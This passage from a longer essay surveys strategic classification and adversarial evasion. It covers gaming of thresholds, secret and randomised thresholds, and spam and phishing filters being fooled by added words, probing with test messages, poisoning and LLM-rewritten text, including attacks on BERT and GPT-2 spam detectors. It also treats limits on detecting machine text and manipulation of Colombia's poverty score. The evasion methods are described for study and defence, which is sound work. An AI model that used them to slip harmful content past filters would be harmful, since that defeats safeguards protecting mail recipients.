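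Suppose a search engine uses such a score to estimate how relevant a website is. Before anyone games the score, the best weight is 1. Once the engine uses it, website owners start inflating their scores, so the engine re-estimates the weight and the owners respond again. The process can settle at a weight, such as 0.7, that fits the data it produces. Frankel and Kartik show that the engine would be more accurate if it committed to a lower weight, such as 0.6.

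We can check this for the simple case in which relevance and gaming ability are uncorrelated. Relative to ignoring the score altogether, the mean squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + k\beta^4$$

The term (1 − *β*)² is the error from giving too little weight to real differences in relevance, and *kβ*⁴ is the error from gaming. If the process settles at a weight of 0.7, *k* is about 0.87. The total error is then 0.87 at a weight of 1, 0.30 at 0.7 and 0.27 at 0.6.

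At a weight of 0.6, though, the new data would seem to justify a weight of about 0.75, so the engine has to stay at 0.6 even though raising the weight looks like an easy improvement. Similarly, a filter's threshold can deter adversaries even when the blocks closest to it are all mistakes. All 150 inputs that the invented filter blocks between 50 and 60 are benign. Raising the threshold to 60 would free them, but harmful inputs that started between 70 and 80 could then get through as well, and the misses would rise from 300 to 400.

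### When changes are cheap or remove the harm

Adversaries in the example stop just under the threshold because lowering the score further takes more effort. If a disguise took 10 units of effort no matter how much it lowered the score, all 500 harmful inputs scoring above 50 would get through, and their senders would have no reason to stop near the threshold.

Researchers often make the cost depend on distance. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) notes that the usual choice is Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much features vary and how they vary together. But a real adversary's costs may be different, since rewriting a whole message with software may take no more effort than changing one word. Some models don't use distance at all. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), a graph specifies which alternatives each sender can reach, and a rejected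 sender moves to one that the classifier accepts. The sender need not choose the alternative closest to the threshold.

In the model by Dalvi and colleagues, each change has its own cost, and the adversary looks for the lowest-cost combination that will get an input through. For inputs far past the threshold, the cost of even that combination usually exceeds the value of success, so the adversary leaves them unchanged. But if one feature has a very low cost to change and strongly affects the score, even those inputs can get through.

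Kantarcioglu and colleagues simulated how an adversary responds when changing its inputs reduces its profit. Good and bad inputs had six numerical features with overlapping distributions. The adversary could transform the bad inputs, and the classifier then adjusted to the result. With both kinds of error weighted equally, about 19% of bad inputs got through before any changes. The adversary raised this to about 50% when changes didn't reduce its profit. When changes reduced the profit from each input, it found almost nothing better than leaving its inputs alone. The simulation considered only one family of transformations, so a more inventive adversary might have done better.

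The penalty for false positives also mattered. When blocking a good input was penalised ten times as heavily as missing a bad one, 61% of bad inputs got through before the adversary changed anything, and 98% got through once it could change them without penalty. In effect, the adversary created class overlap that wasn't there before by making its inputs resemble good ones. Kantarcioglu and colleagues therefore suggest choosing features by how well they would work after the adversary has responded. For spam, they favour the sender's IP address over the wording because it is more expensive to change.

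The worked example also assumes that an input moved from 65 to just under 50 is as harmful as before. But if a spammer gets a message through by removing its malware link, the message is now harmless and the filter has worked. If all 200 altered inputs were like this, none would be false negatives. Other cases fall in between, such as altered spam that still advertises a product but gets fewer replies.

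*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) studies people who can either game a classifier or improve. Gaming takes less effort than improving but may fail, whereas improvement is certain to work. People close to the threshold choose to game, while some people further away choose to improve if the effort required is low enough. If adversaries face similar choices, inputs that need only a small change to get past the classifier are the most likely to remain harmful.

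### Hidden thresholds

Suppose the operator keeps the threshold of 50 secret, and all senders, including honest ones, believe it is 52. Only 50 inputs, 20 harmful and 30 benign, originally score between 50 and 52. But senders who would have lowered their scores to just under 50 now stop just under 52, or change nothing if they already score below 52, and the filter blocks their inputs. The mistake changes the outcome for 350 inputs, 200 harmful and 150 benign.

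*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to people who alter their inputs gathering around the boundary, where small misjudgments matter most. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as a classifier's error rate when it is secret minus its error rate when it is public. In the example, secrecy prevents 200 misses and causes 150 false positives, so it reduces errors and the price of opacity is negative. If the same group had included more than 200 benign inputs, secrecy would have increased errors.

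Ghalme and colleagues find that secrecy can add many errors in experiments with loan data, where many of the people who adapt are creditworthy. They also find that it can particularly hurt applicants with few social connections, who have fewer outcomes to learn from. The case for secrecy is stronger when only adversaries adapt. In the example, secrecy would then prevent the same 200 misses without blocking any more benign inputs.

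A sender who is unsure of the threshold has reason to overshoot. If the threshold is really 50, guessing 48 means lowering the score by two more points than necessary, but a sender who stops just under 52 has wasted the whole effort.

Secrecy may not last long, though. A sender who knows only that the threshold lies between 40 and 60, and who can control an input's score, can find it to within one point in five tests by halving the range each time. People can also learn from each other's results. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) simulated people who pooled reports of a hidden classifier's decisions, 5% of which were false. On credit card fraud data, the hidden classifier at first matched or beat a disclosed random mixture of two classifiers, but it fell behind within 100 reports.

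An operator can also release accurate but incomplete information about the classifier. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues study how to do this so that people's responses make the classifier more accurate. Geary and Gouk's simulation included this kind of partial disclosure, and its advantage also disappeared as people pooled their results.

### Random thresholds

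A random threshold can deter adversaries even if they know how it works. Suppose the filter draws a new threshold for every input, with all values between 40 and 60 equally likely, and the operator announces this. Within that range, lowering a score by one point reduces the chance of being blocked by 5 percentage points. That reduction is worth 1 to the sender, the same as the cost of lowering the score by one point, so nobody gains by altering an input. With a slightly wider range, senders would lose by altering one. The filter lets through half of the 200 harmful inputs between 40 and 60 and blocks half of the 300 benign ones, giving 100 misses and 150 false positives, the same totals as before anyone adapted.

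With a fixed threshold, the last step across it is worth the full 20. A random threshold spreads that value over 20 points, so each step is worth less. The lower weight in Frankel and Kartik's model similarly reduces the reward for inflating a score.

Randomising between different kinds of filter can also work. Suppose one filter checks wording, another checks links, and the operator picks one at random for each input. Fooling either filter takes 15 units of effort and success is worth 20, so a sender would try to fool a single known filter. Against the random pair, fooling one filter works only half the time, for an expected value of 10, and fooling both takes 30 units, so the sender gives up. Geary and Gouk call this effect "deterrence". They point out that the best random mixture can never be worse than the best fixed classifier, since always using the same classifier is a special case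 of a mixture.

Geary and Gouk compared mixtures of two decision trees with the best single tree on datasets about card fraud, credit and house prices. The mixtures were more accurate by up to 13, 8 and 15 percentage points respectively, depending on how hard it was to game the classifier. They offered no benefit when gaming was so hard that nobody did it or so easy that everybody did. Using more than two trees helped little. The people being classified were simulated and always chose their best response, so the results don't show how real adversaries would behave.

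My calculation for the random threshold assumes one attempt per input. If senders can resubmit freely, an input that scores 50 has an even chance of getting through on each attempt, and a 99.9% chance of getting through at least once in ten. The operator could keep the same randomly drawn threshold for everything from one sender, but the sender could then discover it like any other fixed secret threshold.

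Random thresholds also treat identical inputs differently, which may seem unfair to an honest sender whose input is rejected. But *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2022) finds that randomising rewards can reduce some inequalities between groups. Geary and Gouk add that the people being classified need a way to verify that the operator draws at random.

### Honest users who have to adapt

The model by Dalvi and colleagues assumes that innocent inputs never change. That is reasonable for most personal email, since few people reword a message to a friend to get it past a spam filter. But a creditworthy borrower may well open another account to raise a credit score. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures the burden on such people as the average cost a deserving person would have to incur to be accepted.

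In the worked example, a threshold of 60 imposes no burden, because every benign input already scores below it. At 50, the 150 benign senders above the threshold must lower their scores by an average of 5 points, a total burden of 750 points. At 40, all 300 must lower their scores by an average of 10 points, a total of 3,000. The threshold of 40 gives the best accuracy if everyone moves and both errors count equally, but it also places the largest burden on honest senders. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, any institution that improves on the accuracy it would get by ignoring gaming also increases the burden on deserving people.

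The burden is heavier for people who find it harder to change their inputs. Suppose some honest senders in the example pay 4 per point. They can lower their scores by only 5 points, so a threshold of 40 blocks those who started above 45. Adversaries who pay 1 per point can lower their scores by 20, so they still get through if they started at 60 or below. The stricter threshold therefore blocks some honest people while admitting adversaries whose inputs originally looked worse.

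Groups can bear unequal burdens even when their costs are the same. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that, among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. If we assume that each point costs everyone the same, a stricter lending threshold therefore widens the gap in burden between the two groups.

Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often choose a threshold between one that ignores gaming and one that fully accounts for it. They also suggest tightening it gradually, because people don't know a new rule perfectly at first. Self-published romance authors, for instance, traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations. Setting the threshold for skilled gaming from the start would burden honest users before most adversaries had learned to evade it.

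## Spam filters, from added words to generated text

The long history of email spam provides a way to check this theory. Sahami and colleagues proposed a statistical spam filter in 1998, and spammers soon learned to get past such filters by adding innocent words or breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Experiments since then show that small changes can get a lot of spam through, but they provide much less evidence that the resulting messages are hard for a person to judge.

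### How a Bayesian filter adds up evidence

The 1998 filter used naive Bayes, which became the most popular method for filtering spam. It learns from mail that people have labelled as spam or legitimate, and compares how often each word occurs in the two kinds. A word that is ten times as common in spam multiplies the odds that a message is spam by ten, and a word that is four times as common in legitimate mail divides those odds by four.

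Suppose that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and that a spammer adds three office words to an advertisement for diet pills. With invented figures, the filter's calculation might run as follows:

| Word | Effect on the odds | Odds of spam so far |
|---|---|---|
| pills | × 10 | 10 to 1 |
| discount | × 4 | 40 to 1 |
| order | × 5 | 200 to 1 |
| meeting (added) | ÷ 4 | 50 to 1 |
| Thursday (added) | ÷ 3 | about 17 to 1 |
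| agenda (added) | ÷ 5 | about 3 to 1 |

If losing a legitimate message is ten times as bad as delivering spam, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam are at least 10 to 1. With that threshold, it blocks the original advertisement but delivers the version with the added words.

In practice, filters take logarithms, so that they can add instead of multiplying:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid\text{message})}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid\text{message})} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

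Each word *w* then has a fixed weight, positive if it is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. A message's score is the sum of its words' weights.

The method is called "naive" because it assumes that, within each kind of mail, words occur independently of one another. The filter therefore can't detect that an agenda has nothing to do with diet pills, which a person would notice at once. The disguised message scores a little below the threshold, so the filter's classification is uncertain, but the message isn't in the ambiguous region.

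### A filter that expects disguises

Dalvi and colleagues tested their game between a filter and a spammer on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam. The spammer gained 20 points for getting a spam message through and lost 1 point for each added word, which allowed up to 20 added words. The spammer knew the filter's weights exactly. In other versions, the spammer lost points for each added character or could only swap words for synonyms.

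The researchers also built a filter to account for these disguises. When a message looked innocent, it identified which spam messages a spammer would have turned into that message, and counted their probability as evidence of spam. The table gives the number of spam messages that each filter missed when a false positive was ten times as bad as a false negative.

| What the spammer could do | Ordinary filter | Filter that expected disguises |
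|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter. A filter designed to account for added words missed no more spam than the ordinary filter had missed before the spammer changed anything.

It also produced fewer false positives. The ordinary filter blocked two legitimate messages, and the new one blocked none when the spammer added words. As in the previous section's worked example, a message that still looked slightly suspicious was probably legitimate, because the spammer had disguised the spam.

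The experiment gave both sides unusual advantages. The spammer knew exactly how the ordinary filter worked, while the improved filter was given the spammer's costs and the spammer was unaware of the improvement. All the legitimate mail was about linguistics, so it probably supplied words that were rare in spam and therefore very effective as disguises.

Dalvi and colleagues then let the spammer and the filter respond to each other repeatedly. When the spammer could add words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that the spammer added in one round became common in spam and stopped working, so the spammer dropped them. The words then became rare in spam again and worked again.

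### Learning about a filter by testing it

Real spammers don't know a filter's weights, but they can send test messages to an account that the filter protects and see which ones it blocks. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, measured how well this would work. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The filters used almost 290,000 features, most of which an outsider could not easily guess or change. One filter used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up weights but chooses them to predict the labels as well as possible. Each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, although some of that mail was probably spam that users had mislabelled.

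A search program then looked for the smallest set of word changes that would get a given spam message through. The median was 23 changes for naive Bayes and 10 for maximum entropy. More than half of the sets it found had at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and none had over 50% more. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search never found a starting point.

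Some messages were much harder to disguise. The worst case took 723 changes against naive Bayes and 49 against maximum entropy. If each change takes effort, a spammer would abandon such messages and send the ones that started closer to the threshold.

The search needed a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. When Lowd and Meek limited it to the 1,000 most common English words in their data, those figures fell to 25,000 and 10,000, while the number of changes rose only to 34 and 12. A spammer willing to make slightly more changes could therefore send about nine-tenths fewer test messages.

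A spammer who sends the same advertisement to millions of people can also reuse one list of words. In a companion paper, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through:

| Testing | Words added, naive Bayes | Words added, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
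| About 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Whether the testing is worthwhile depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it gets 10 million advertisements through, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

Without feedback, the choice of words mattered a lot. The figures of 112 and 149 came from comparing public collections of ordinary English and of spam. A spammer who used common English words instead would have needed 845 to 2,110. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because many spammers had already tried them.

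The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to fool once a spammer could test it. At the same false-positive rate, it missed 31% less spam, partly because it gave some words very large weights. The feature that most strongly indicated legitimate mail could move a typical blocked message 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained the maximum entropy filter to use smaller weights, spammers needed 60% to 100% more words to fool it. Frankel and Kartik recommend the same trade, in which a decision-maker relies less on evidence that people can manipulate.

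Retraining worked better. The word lists made naive Bayes block 63% to 87% less spam, and maximum entropy over 99% less. After Lowd and Meek added disguised messages to the training data, both filters blocked about as much disguised spam as they had ordinary spam before. But the spammers in this test kept using the same list of words after retraining. The researchers say they assume, and hope, that a provider can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words.

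These experiments show that a spammer can find a nearly minimal disguise, but not that real spammers stop there. The researchers designed the search program to minimise the number of changes. A spammer who has a list of effective words loses little by adding fifty instead of thirty, and gains some protection if the filter's threshold moves.

### How spammers got feedback

In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the published attacks on Bayesian filters and found that feedback on which messages were delivered made the largest difference. In his own earlier test, adding random words to a short spam message got only 0.04% of the copies delivered. With feedback, he found a small set of words that worked, though finding them took 10,000 messages to a single user.

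Besides test accounts, spammers had several sources of feedback. They could include a remote image in a message, and their server would record a visit when the recipient opened the message. Mail servers also returned error codes and notices of failed delivery. Email programs can block remote images, and providers can stop sending informative errors. Test accounts are harder to deal with because anyone can open one at a large public provider.

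Feedback from one account is less useful to a spammer if each recipient has a personal filter. Graham-Cumming quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who argued in 2002 that the most innocent words in a person's mail are work terms and the names of friends, which a spammer can't guess. Lowd and Meek instead used filters shared by all users, because most people labelled too few messages to train their own.

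Retraining can also cause harm. In a 2004 experiment that Graham-Cumming describes, Stern, Mason and Shepherd put common English words into the spam used to train a filter. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and blocked more legitimate mail. In one test, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 94% to 84%, and in another from 84% to 67%. Adding common words to spam can therefore make a filter block legitimate mail, even if the spam doesn't get through.

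Some attacks work but take too many messages to be practical. Graham-Cumming flooded a filter with 341,700 meaningless messages to dilute what it had learned about spam. As a result, 101 of 3,417 real spam messages got through, or about one for every 3,400 meaningless messages.

### Evidence that wording cannot change

Graham-Cumming notes that most Bayesian filters relied heavily on a message's headers, the technical lines that record where it came from, as well as its words. He reports that critics dismissed one successful word attack because the test messages had almost no header information.

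In the example above, the added words lowered the odds that the diet-pill message was spam to about 3 to 1. Suppose the filter also uses the age of the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign). The domain is a day old, and domains that new are 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. This raises the odds to about 67 to 1, and the filter blocks the message. The spammer could add more innocent words, but that wouldn't change the domain's age.

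Sender reputation is a record of what a domain or server has sent before and how recipients reacted. It is only useful if the filter knows who really sent the message, and the original design of email let anyone write any address in the "From" line. Mail providers gradually adopted three standards to fix this:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain publish a list of servers that may send its mail.
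- **DKIM** adds a digital signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- **DMARC** checks that the domain in the "From" line matches the one that passed either test, and lets the owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

Google and Yahoo began to require all three from bulk senders in 2024.

Authentication proves which domain a message came from, but a spammer can register a new domain and authenticate it correctly. The filter then has no history for that domain, which is itself a reason for suspicion. A spammer can also break into an account with a good reputation. Spammers can still use both methods, but each new domain or stolen account takes money or effort to obtain, while rewording a message takes almost none. The domain or account also loses its value once recipients start to complain.

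For the same reason, this evidence is more useful against deceptive mail than against unwanted advertising. A shop that sends gray mail has a real domain and usually a long history.

### How much malicious mail is machine-written

Lowd and Meek noted in 2005 that a reader, or a better filter, could spot a list of unrelated words at the end of an advertisement. They suggested that a spammer might use a language model to turn the list into sentences. This would remove the most obvious sign of tampering and bring the message closer to one that a person might hesitate to classify.

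Spammers now use language models widely. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports a study that the email security company did with Columbia University and the University of Chicago, using unwanted and malicious mail from February 2022 to April 2025. The researchers trained programs to recognise machine-written text. They assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they counted any earlier email that a program flagged as a false positive. By April 2025, the programs classed 51% of spam as machine-written, compared with 14% of business email compromise attacks, in which a criminal typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

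The machine-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes, but they conveyed no more urgency than the others. Some were reworded versions of the same message, and Barracuda thinks attackers were testing which wording gets past filters and attracts more clicks. The company concludes that attackers mainly use AI to polish their messages and have not yet changed their tactics. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon of Columbia, one of the researchers, isn't worried by the figure as long as machine-written spam remains text.

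The study covered only emails that Barracuda had detected, so the 51% describes spam that a filter caught. The share among spam that got through could be higher or lower.

Other estimates are larger. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of phishing written with language models, cites an industry report in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use, which may be a looser test than Barracuda's. The review also cites a Microsoft article from April 2026 that reports click rates of up to 54% for phishing campaigns that used AI, compared with about 12% for traditional ones. This suggests that people find the messages plausible, although the 54% is a maximum and the 12% is a typical rate.

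Some phishing also imitates mail that recipients already find hard to classify. Cloudflare, an internet security company, describes a persistent pattern of phishing that looks like a sales pitch from one business to another. Honest companies send many such pitches to strangers, so an unexpected offer from an unknown firm is weak evidence of phishing. Of the evidence from email, this comes closest to showing that adversaries choose ambiguous inputs, but Cloudflare sells protection against such mail.

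### Tests on rewritten messages

Chen and colleagues tested ten phishing detectors, five from academic papers and five from industry, on human-written and machine-written mail. They scored each detector on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on the machine-written mail. SecureNet, which did best on human-written mail, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The two sets of mail came from different sources and may have differed in other ways, so the drop doesn't show that machine writing caused the errors.

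A second test controlled for this by rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages in different ways. The scores below are for a method that mostly replaced words with synonyms and one that let a language model rewrite freely.

| Detector | Synonyms | Free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Free rewriting made phishing much harder for three of these detectors to recognise, while the old open-source filter SpamAssassin did better on the rewritten messages. Rewriting therefore makes a message harder to classify only for filters that depend on what the rewriting removed.

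Chen and colleagues compared the freely rewritten messages that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed with those they caught. The missed messages were 36 to 38 percentage points less likely to mention a login or account, and 31 to 39 points less likely to ask explicitly for information. They also used urgent language less often. They had the same aim as the originals but looked more like ordinary correspondence, as would be expected if errors concentrate among ambiguous inputs. However, the researchers didn't ask people to judge the messages, and a careful reader who checked the link might still have recognised many as phishing.

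Honest senders also use language models, which can make legitimate mail more like phishing. Chen and colleagues measured combinations of persuasive techniques, such as an appeal to authority together with friendliness. In human-written mail, every combination they reported was stronger in phishing than in legitimate mail. In machine-written mail, only two combinations were still stronger in phishing, and only very slightly. Language models had made phishing more persuasive, but for most combinations they had strengthened legitimate mail even more.

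The choice of language model also affected detection. When DeepSeek wrote the phishing messages, SecureNet caught only 7.4% of them, while another detector, XGBoost, caught 87.8%. The two detectors had almost the same overall score, about 0.20, which also counts mistakes on legitimate mail. XGBoost therefore probably caught more phishing because it flagged far more mail overall, including legitimate messages. The gap is weak evidence that SecureNet missed messages that were easy to recognise.

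The same trade-off complicates a more encouraging result. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 189 phishing emails in professional language. Three general-purpose language models could almost always recognise the originals, and they still caught most of the rewritten versions. Grok-3 missed none, GPT-4o missed 8 and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24. In another part of the study, Grok-3 wrongly flagged 24.1% of 170 legitimate English emails, GPT-4o 10.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 2.4%. The models that missed fewer phishing emails wrongly flagged more legitimate ones, so Grok-3's perfect result may reflect a greater tendency to flag any email, and a provider couldn't use a filter that blocks almost a quarter of legitimate mail.

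Commercial email services also differ in this way. Researchers at Teesside University sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 to accounts at three providers. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, while Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%. But Yahoo also treated 58% to 66% of legitimate machine-written emails as spam. It was at most about 1.6 times as likely to block a phishing email as a legitimate one, so a block was very weak evidence of phishing. The sample is small, and the results reflect a few test senders more than a provider's normal traffic.

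Adding words to spam is an old trick that still works against some newer filters. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained the early language models GPT-2 and BERT to recognise spam and found that words chosen by studying a different, simpler classifier could fool them. An attacker may therefore not need to test the actual target. However, these filters were probably easier to fool because they read only the first 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of each message, so words added near the start could push much of the original text past that limit.

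Deliberate misspellings are easier to undo. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, used a program that altered individual characters until a phishing email got past a classifier. Against one simple model, it succeeded in 97% of attempts. After ordinary text cleaning, the model recognised only 16% of the successful emails. A version that also corrected spelling and separated words that had been run together recognised 94%. The attack program hadn't been designed to survive spelling correction, so a spammer who knew about the correction might do better. But deliberate misspellings, unlike good prose, are rare in legitimate mail, so a filter can learn to look for them.

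### A limit on telling two kinds of text apart

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) used two measures to prove a limit on how well any detector can distinguish generated text from human writing. The limit depends on how similar the two kinds of text are, which matters if language models write more and more like people.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a detector ranks texts across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

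Total variation distance, or TV, measures how different the two sources are. Any set of texts, such as those containing a certain phrase, has one probability of including a machine-written text and another of including a human-written one. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any set. It is 0 if both sources are equally likely to produce any given text and 1 if they never produce the same text.

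The limit, as *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) states it, is

$$\text{AUROC} \leq \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

The texts that a detector flags at a given threshold form a set, so the share of machine texts it catches can't exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV. The limit above is the area under the curve that plots the highest catch rate this rule allows at each false-positive rate.

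For a TV of 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. For a TV of 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an ideal detector could catch at most 51% of machine-written texts when TV is 0.5 and 11% when it is 0.1. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated TV for several language models and found that it fell as the models became more advanced.

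The proof of the limit on telling machine text from human text doesn't depend on what the two groups are, so it applies equally to phishing and legitimate mail, or to any harmful and benign inputs. The total variation distance (TV) between the groups can differ in each case, however. Machine-written text could become identical to human text while phishing remained easy to distinguish from legitimate mail, because a phishing email still has to get the recipient to click, pay or reveal something. Conversely, a filter that recognised machine-written text perfectly would be a poor phishing filter if honest companies used the same language models.

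TV also depends on what information the detector has. Suppose the TV between the text of phishing and legitimate emails is only 0.1. If 60% of the phishing emails and 5% of the legitimate ones come from newly registered domains, TV is at least 0.55 for a filter that also sees the domain. The limit on its AUROC rises from 0.595 to about 0.90, or more if other evidence helps. Better writing can make an email's text less useful to a filter without affecting the evidence about its sender.

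### Many messages from one source

The limit assumes that a detector judges one text at a time. Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection becomes possible again if the detector can judge many texts from the same source together. If the distributions of human and machine text differ at all, the total variation distance between collections of each approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow.

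For example, suppose the only difference is that a certain phrase appears in 55% of machine-written messages and 45% of human ones, which makes TV 0.1. A detector that looks for the phrase in one message will be right 55% of the time if both sources are equally common. With 100 independent messages from one source, it can guess "machine" if the phrase appears in more than half, and it will be right about 84% of the time. With 500 messages, it will be right almost 99% of the time. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, notes that Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a version for texts that aren't independent.

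The same argument applies to harmful and benign mail. A spammer who sends a million advertisements gives a large provider a million chances to notice a pattern, and recipients' complaints add more evidence. Sender reputation similarly combines weak evidence from many messages into a judgment about their source.

To use this method, though, the provider has to know which messages belong together. Spammers can spread a campaign over many domains, and the reworded variants that Barracuda found may make copies harder to match. Identical copies would add little anyway, because the calculation depends on each message providing some new information about the source.

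Pooling helps least against an attacker who sends very little. A criminal might use a supplier's stolen email account to send a finance director a single message, asking for the next invoice to be paid into a new bank account. The filter then has only one message to judge, from a sender with a good record. Real suppliers change banks too, so the director may have to telephone the supplier to check that the request is genuine.

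## Fraud controls and eligibility scores with known thresholds

Outsiders rarely know a spam filter's threshold, so there is little direct evidence of where real spammers stop adjusting their messages. Some welfare programmes and financial controls are easier to study because they compare a simple number with a published cut-off. If people push cases across the cut-off, researchers can count the cases that bunch just past it.

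### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began scoring families by how poor they were, to direct social spending to those most in need. Municipal staff interviewed families about their schooling, housing, utilities and income, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. After 2002 the score was also used to decide who got other benefits, such as educational subsidies and food for the elderly.

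Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records of about 18 million people in towns and cities, collected between 1994 and 2003. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software that calculated the scores, but each municipality chose when to hold interviews and processed the answers itself. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

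Camacho and Conover then estimated how sharply the number of people dropped just above 47. In the table, 0 means no drop, and larger numbers mean bigger drops.

| Year of interview | Estimated drop just above 47 |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.03 |
| 1995 | 0.08 |
| 1996 | 0.08 |
| 1997 | 0.02 |
| 1998 | 0.87 |
| 1999 | 1.21 |
| 2000 | 1.42 |
| 2001 | 1.68 |
| 2002 | 1.57 |
| 2003 | 1.55 |

The first four estimates are too small to distinguish from zero, while the other six are highly significant. Before 1998, some local politicians seem to have used the programme differently, holding more interviews around mayoral elections. Many people then believed that an interview was enough to qualify. As they learned that they needed a low score, and officials learned how to produce one, the surges in interviews faded and the drop at 47 appeared.

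Most of the manipulation was in the answers. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, the results mostly matched the official scores and dropped at the same point. They also found about 415,000 people whose families had almost the same answers as another family interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of respondents in a 1993 national survey.

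One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. That is 16 points below the cut-off of 47, much further than necessary. Someone who has found one set of answers that qualifies can copy it with almost no effort, and has no reason to look for answers that score closer to 47. The Colombian data therefore contain both bunching and the overshooting we would expect when answers are easy to change.

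Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations. Colombia's 1999 recession could have made more families poor, but applying the formula to separate household surveys from 1997 and 2003 produced no drop at 47. The formula didn't cause the drop either, since the number of possible combinations of answers changes smoothly from one score to the next. They also found no sign that officials interviewed poorer neighbourhoods later, and doing so would have lowered scores generally without creating a sharp drop at 47.

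In the six months before a mayoral election, the drop was also larger in municipalities where the previous race had been close, so politicians had more to gain. This pattern disappeared at other times, as we would expect if officials were trading low scores for votes. However, the pre-election comparison used only 132 observations.

By a rough estimate, three million people had their scores changed. The government introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret. That may have made manipulation harder, but Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating the new system too.

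This is more direct evidence of movement to a threshold than any from email, but the setting made manipulation unusually easy. The formula was a fixed sum of points for about 24 answers, and the officials who knew the points also handled the data. Someone trying to evade a spam filter or an AI safety classifier seldom has either advantage.

The bunching also doesn't show that the wrongly accepted families were hard to judge. A family with a true score of 48 is about as poor as one with 46, so it is a borderline case. But a family with a true score of 70 could get the same recorded score through false answers, although an honest interviewer who visited its home would probably notice.

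### How a density test detects manipulation

Economists often measure a programme's effects by comparing people just on either side of its cut-off, who should otherwise be alike. The comparison can fail if people choose their side. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed a test for this and explained it with an imaginary drug trial. A doctor assigns heart patients at random to two waiting rooms, planning to give a drug to everyone in room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. If some patients learn of the plan, they will move to room A, and it will become crowded. The test looks for similar crowding on one side of a cut-off:

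1. Count the cases in narrow bands of the score, making sure that no band includes cases from both sides of the cut-off.
2. Smooth the counts on each side separately, giving the most weight to the bands nearest the cut-off.
3. Use each smoothed line to estimate the height of the distribution at the cut-off, and compare the two heights.

The result is the difference between their logarithms:

$$\hat\theta = \ln(\text{height just above}) - \ln(\text{height just below})$$

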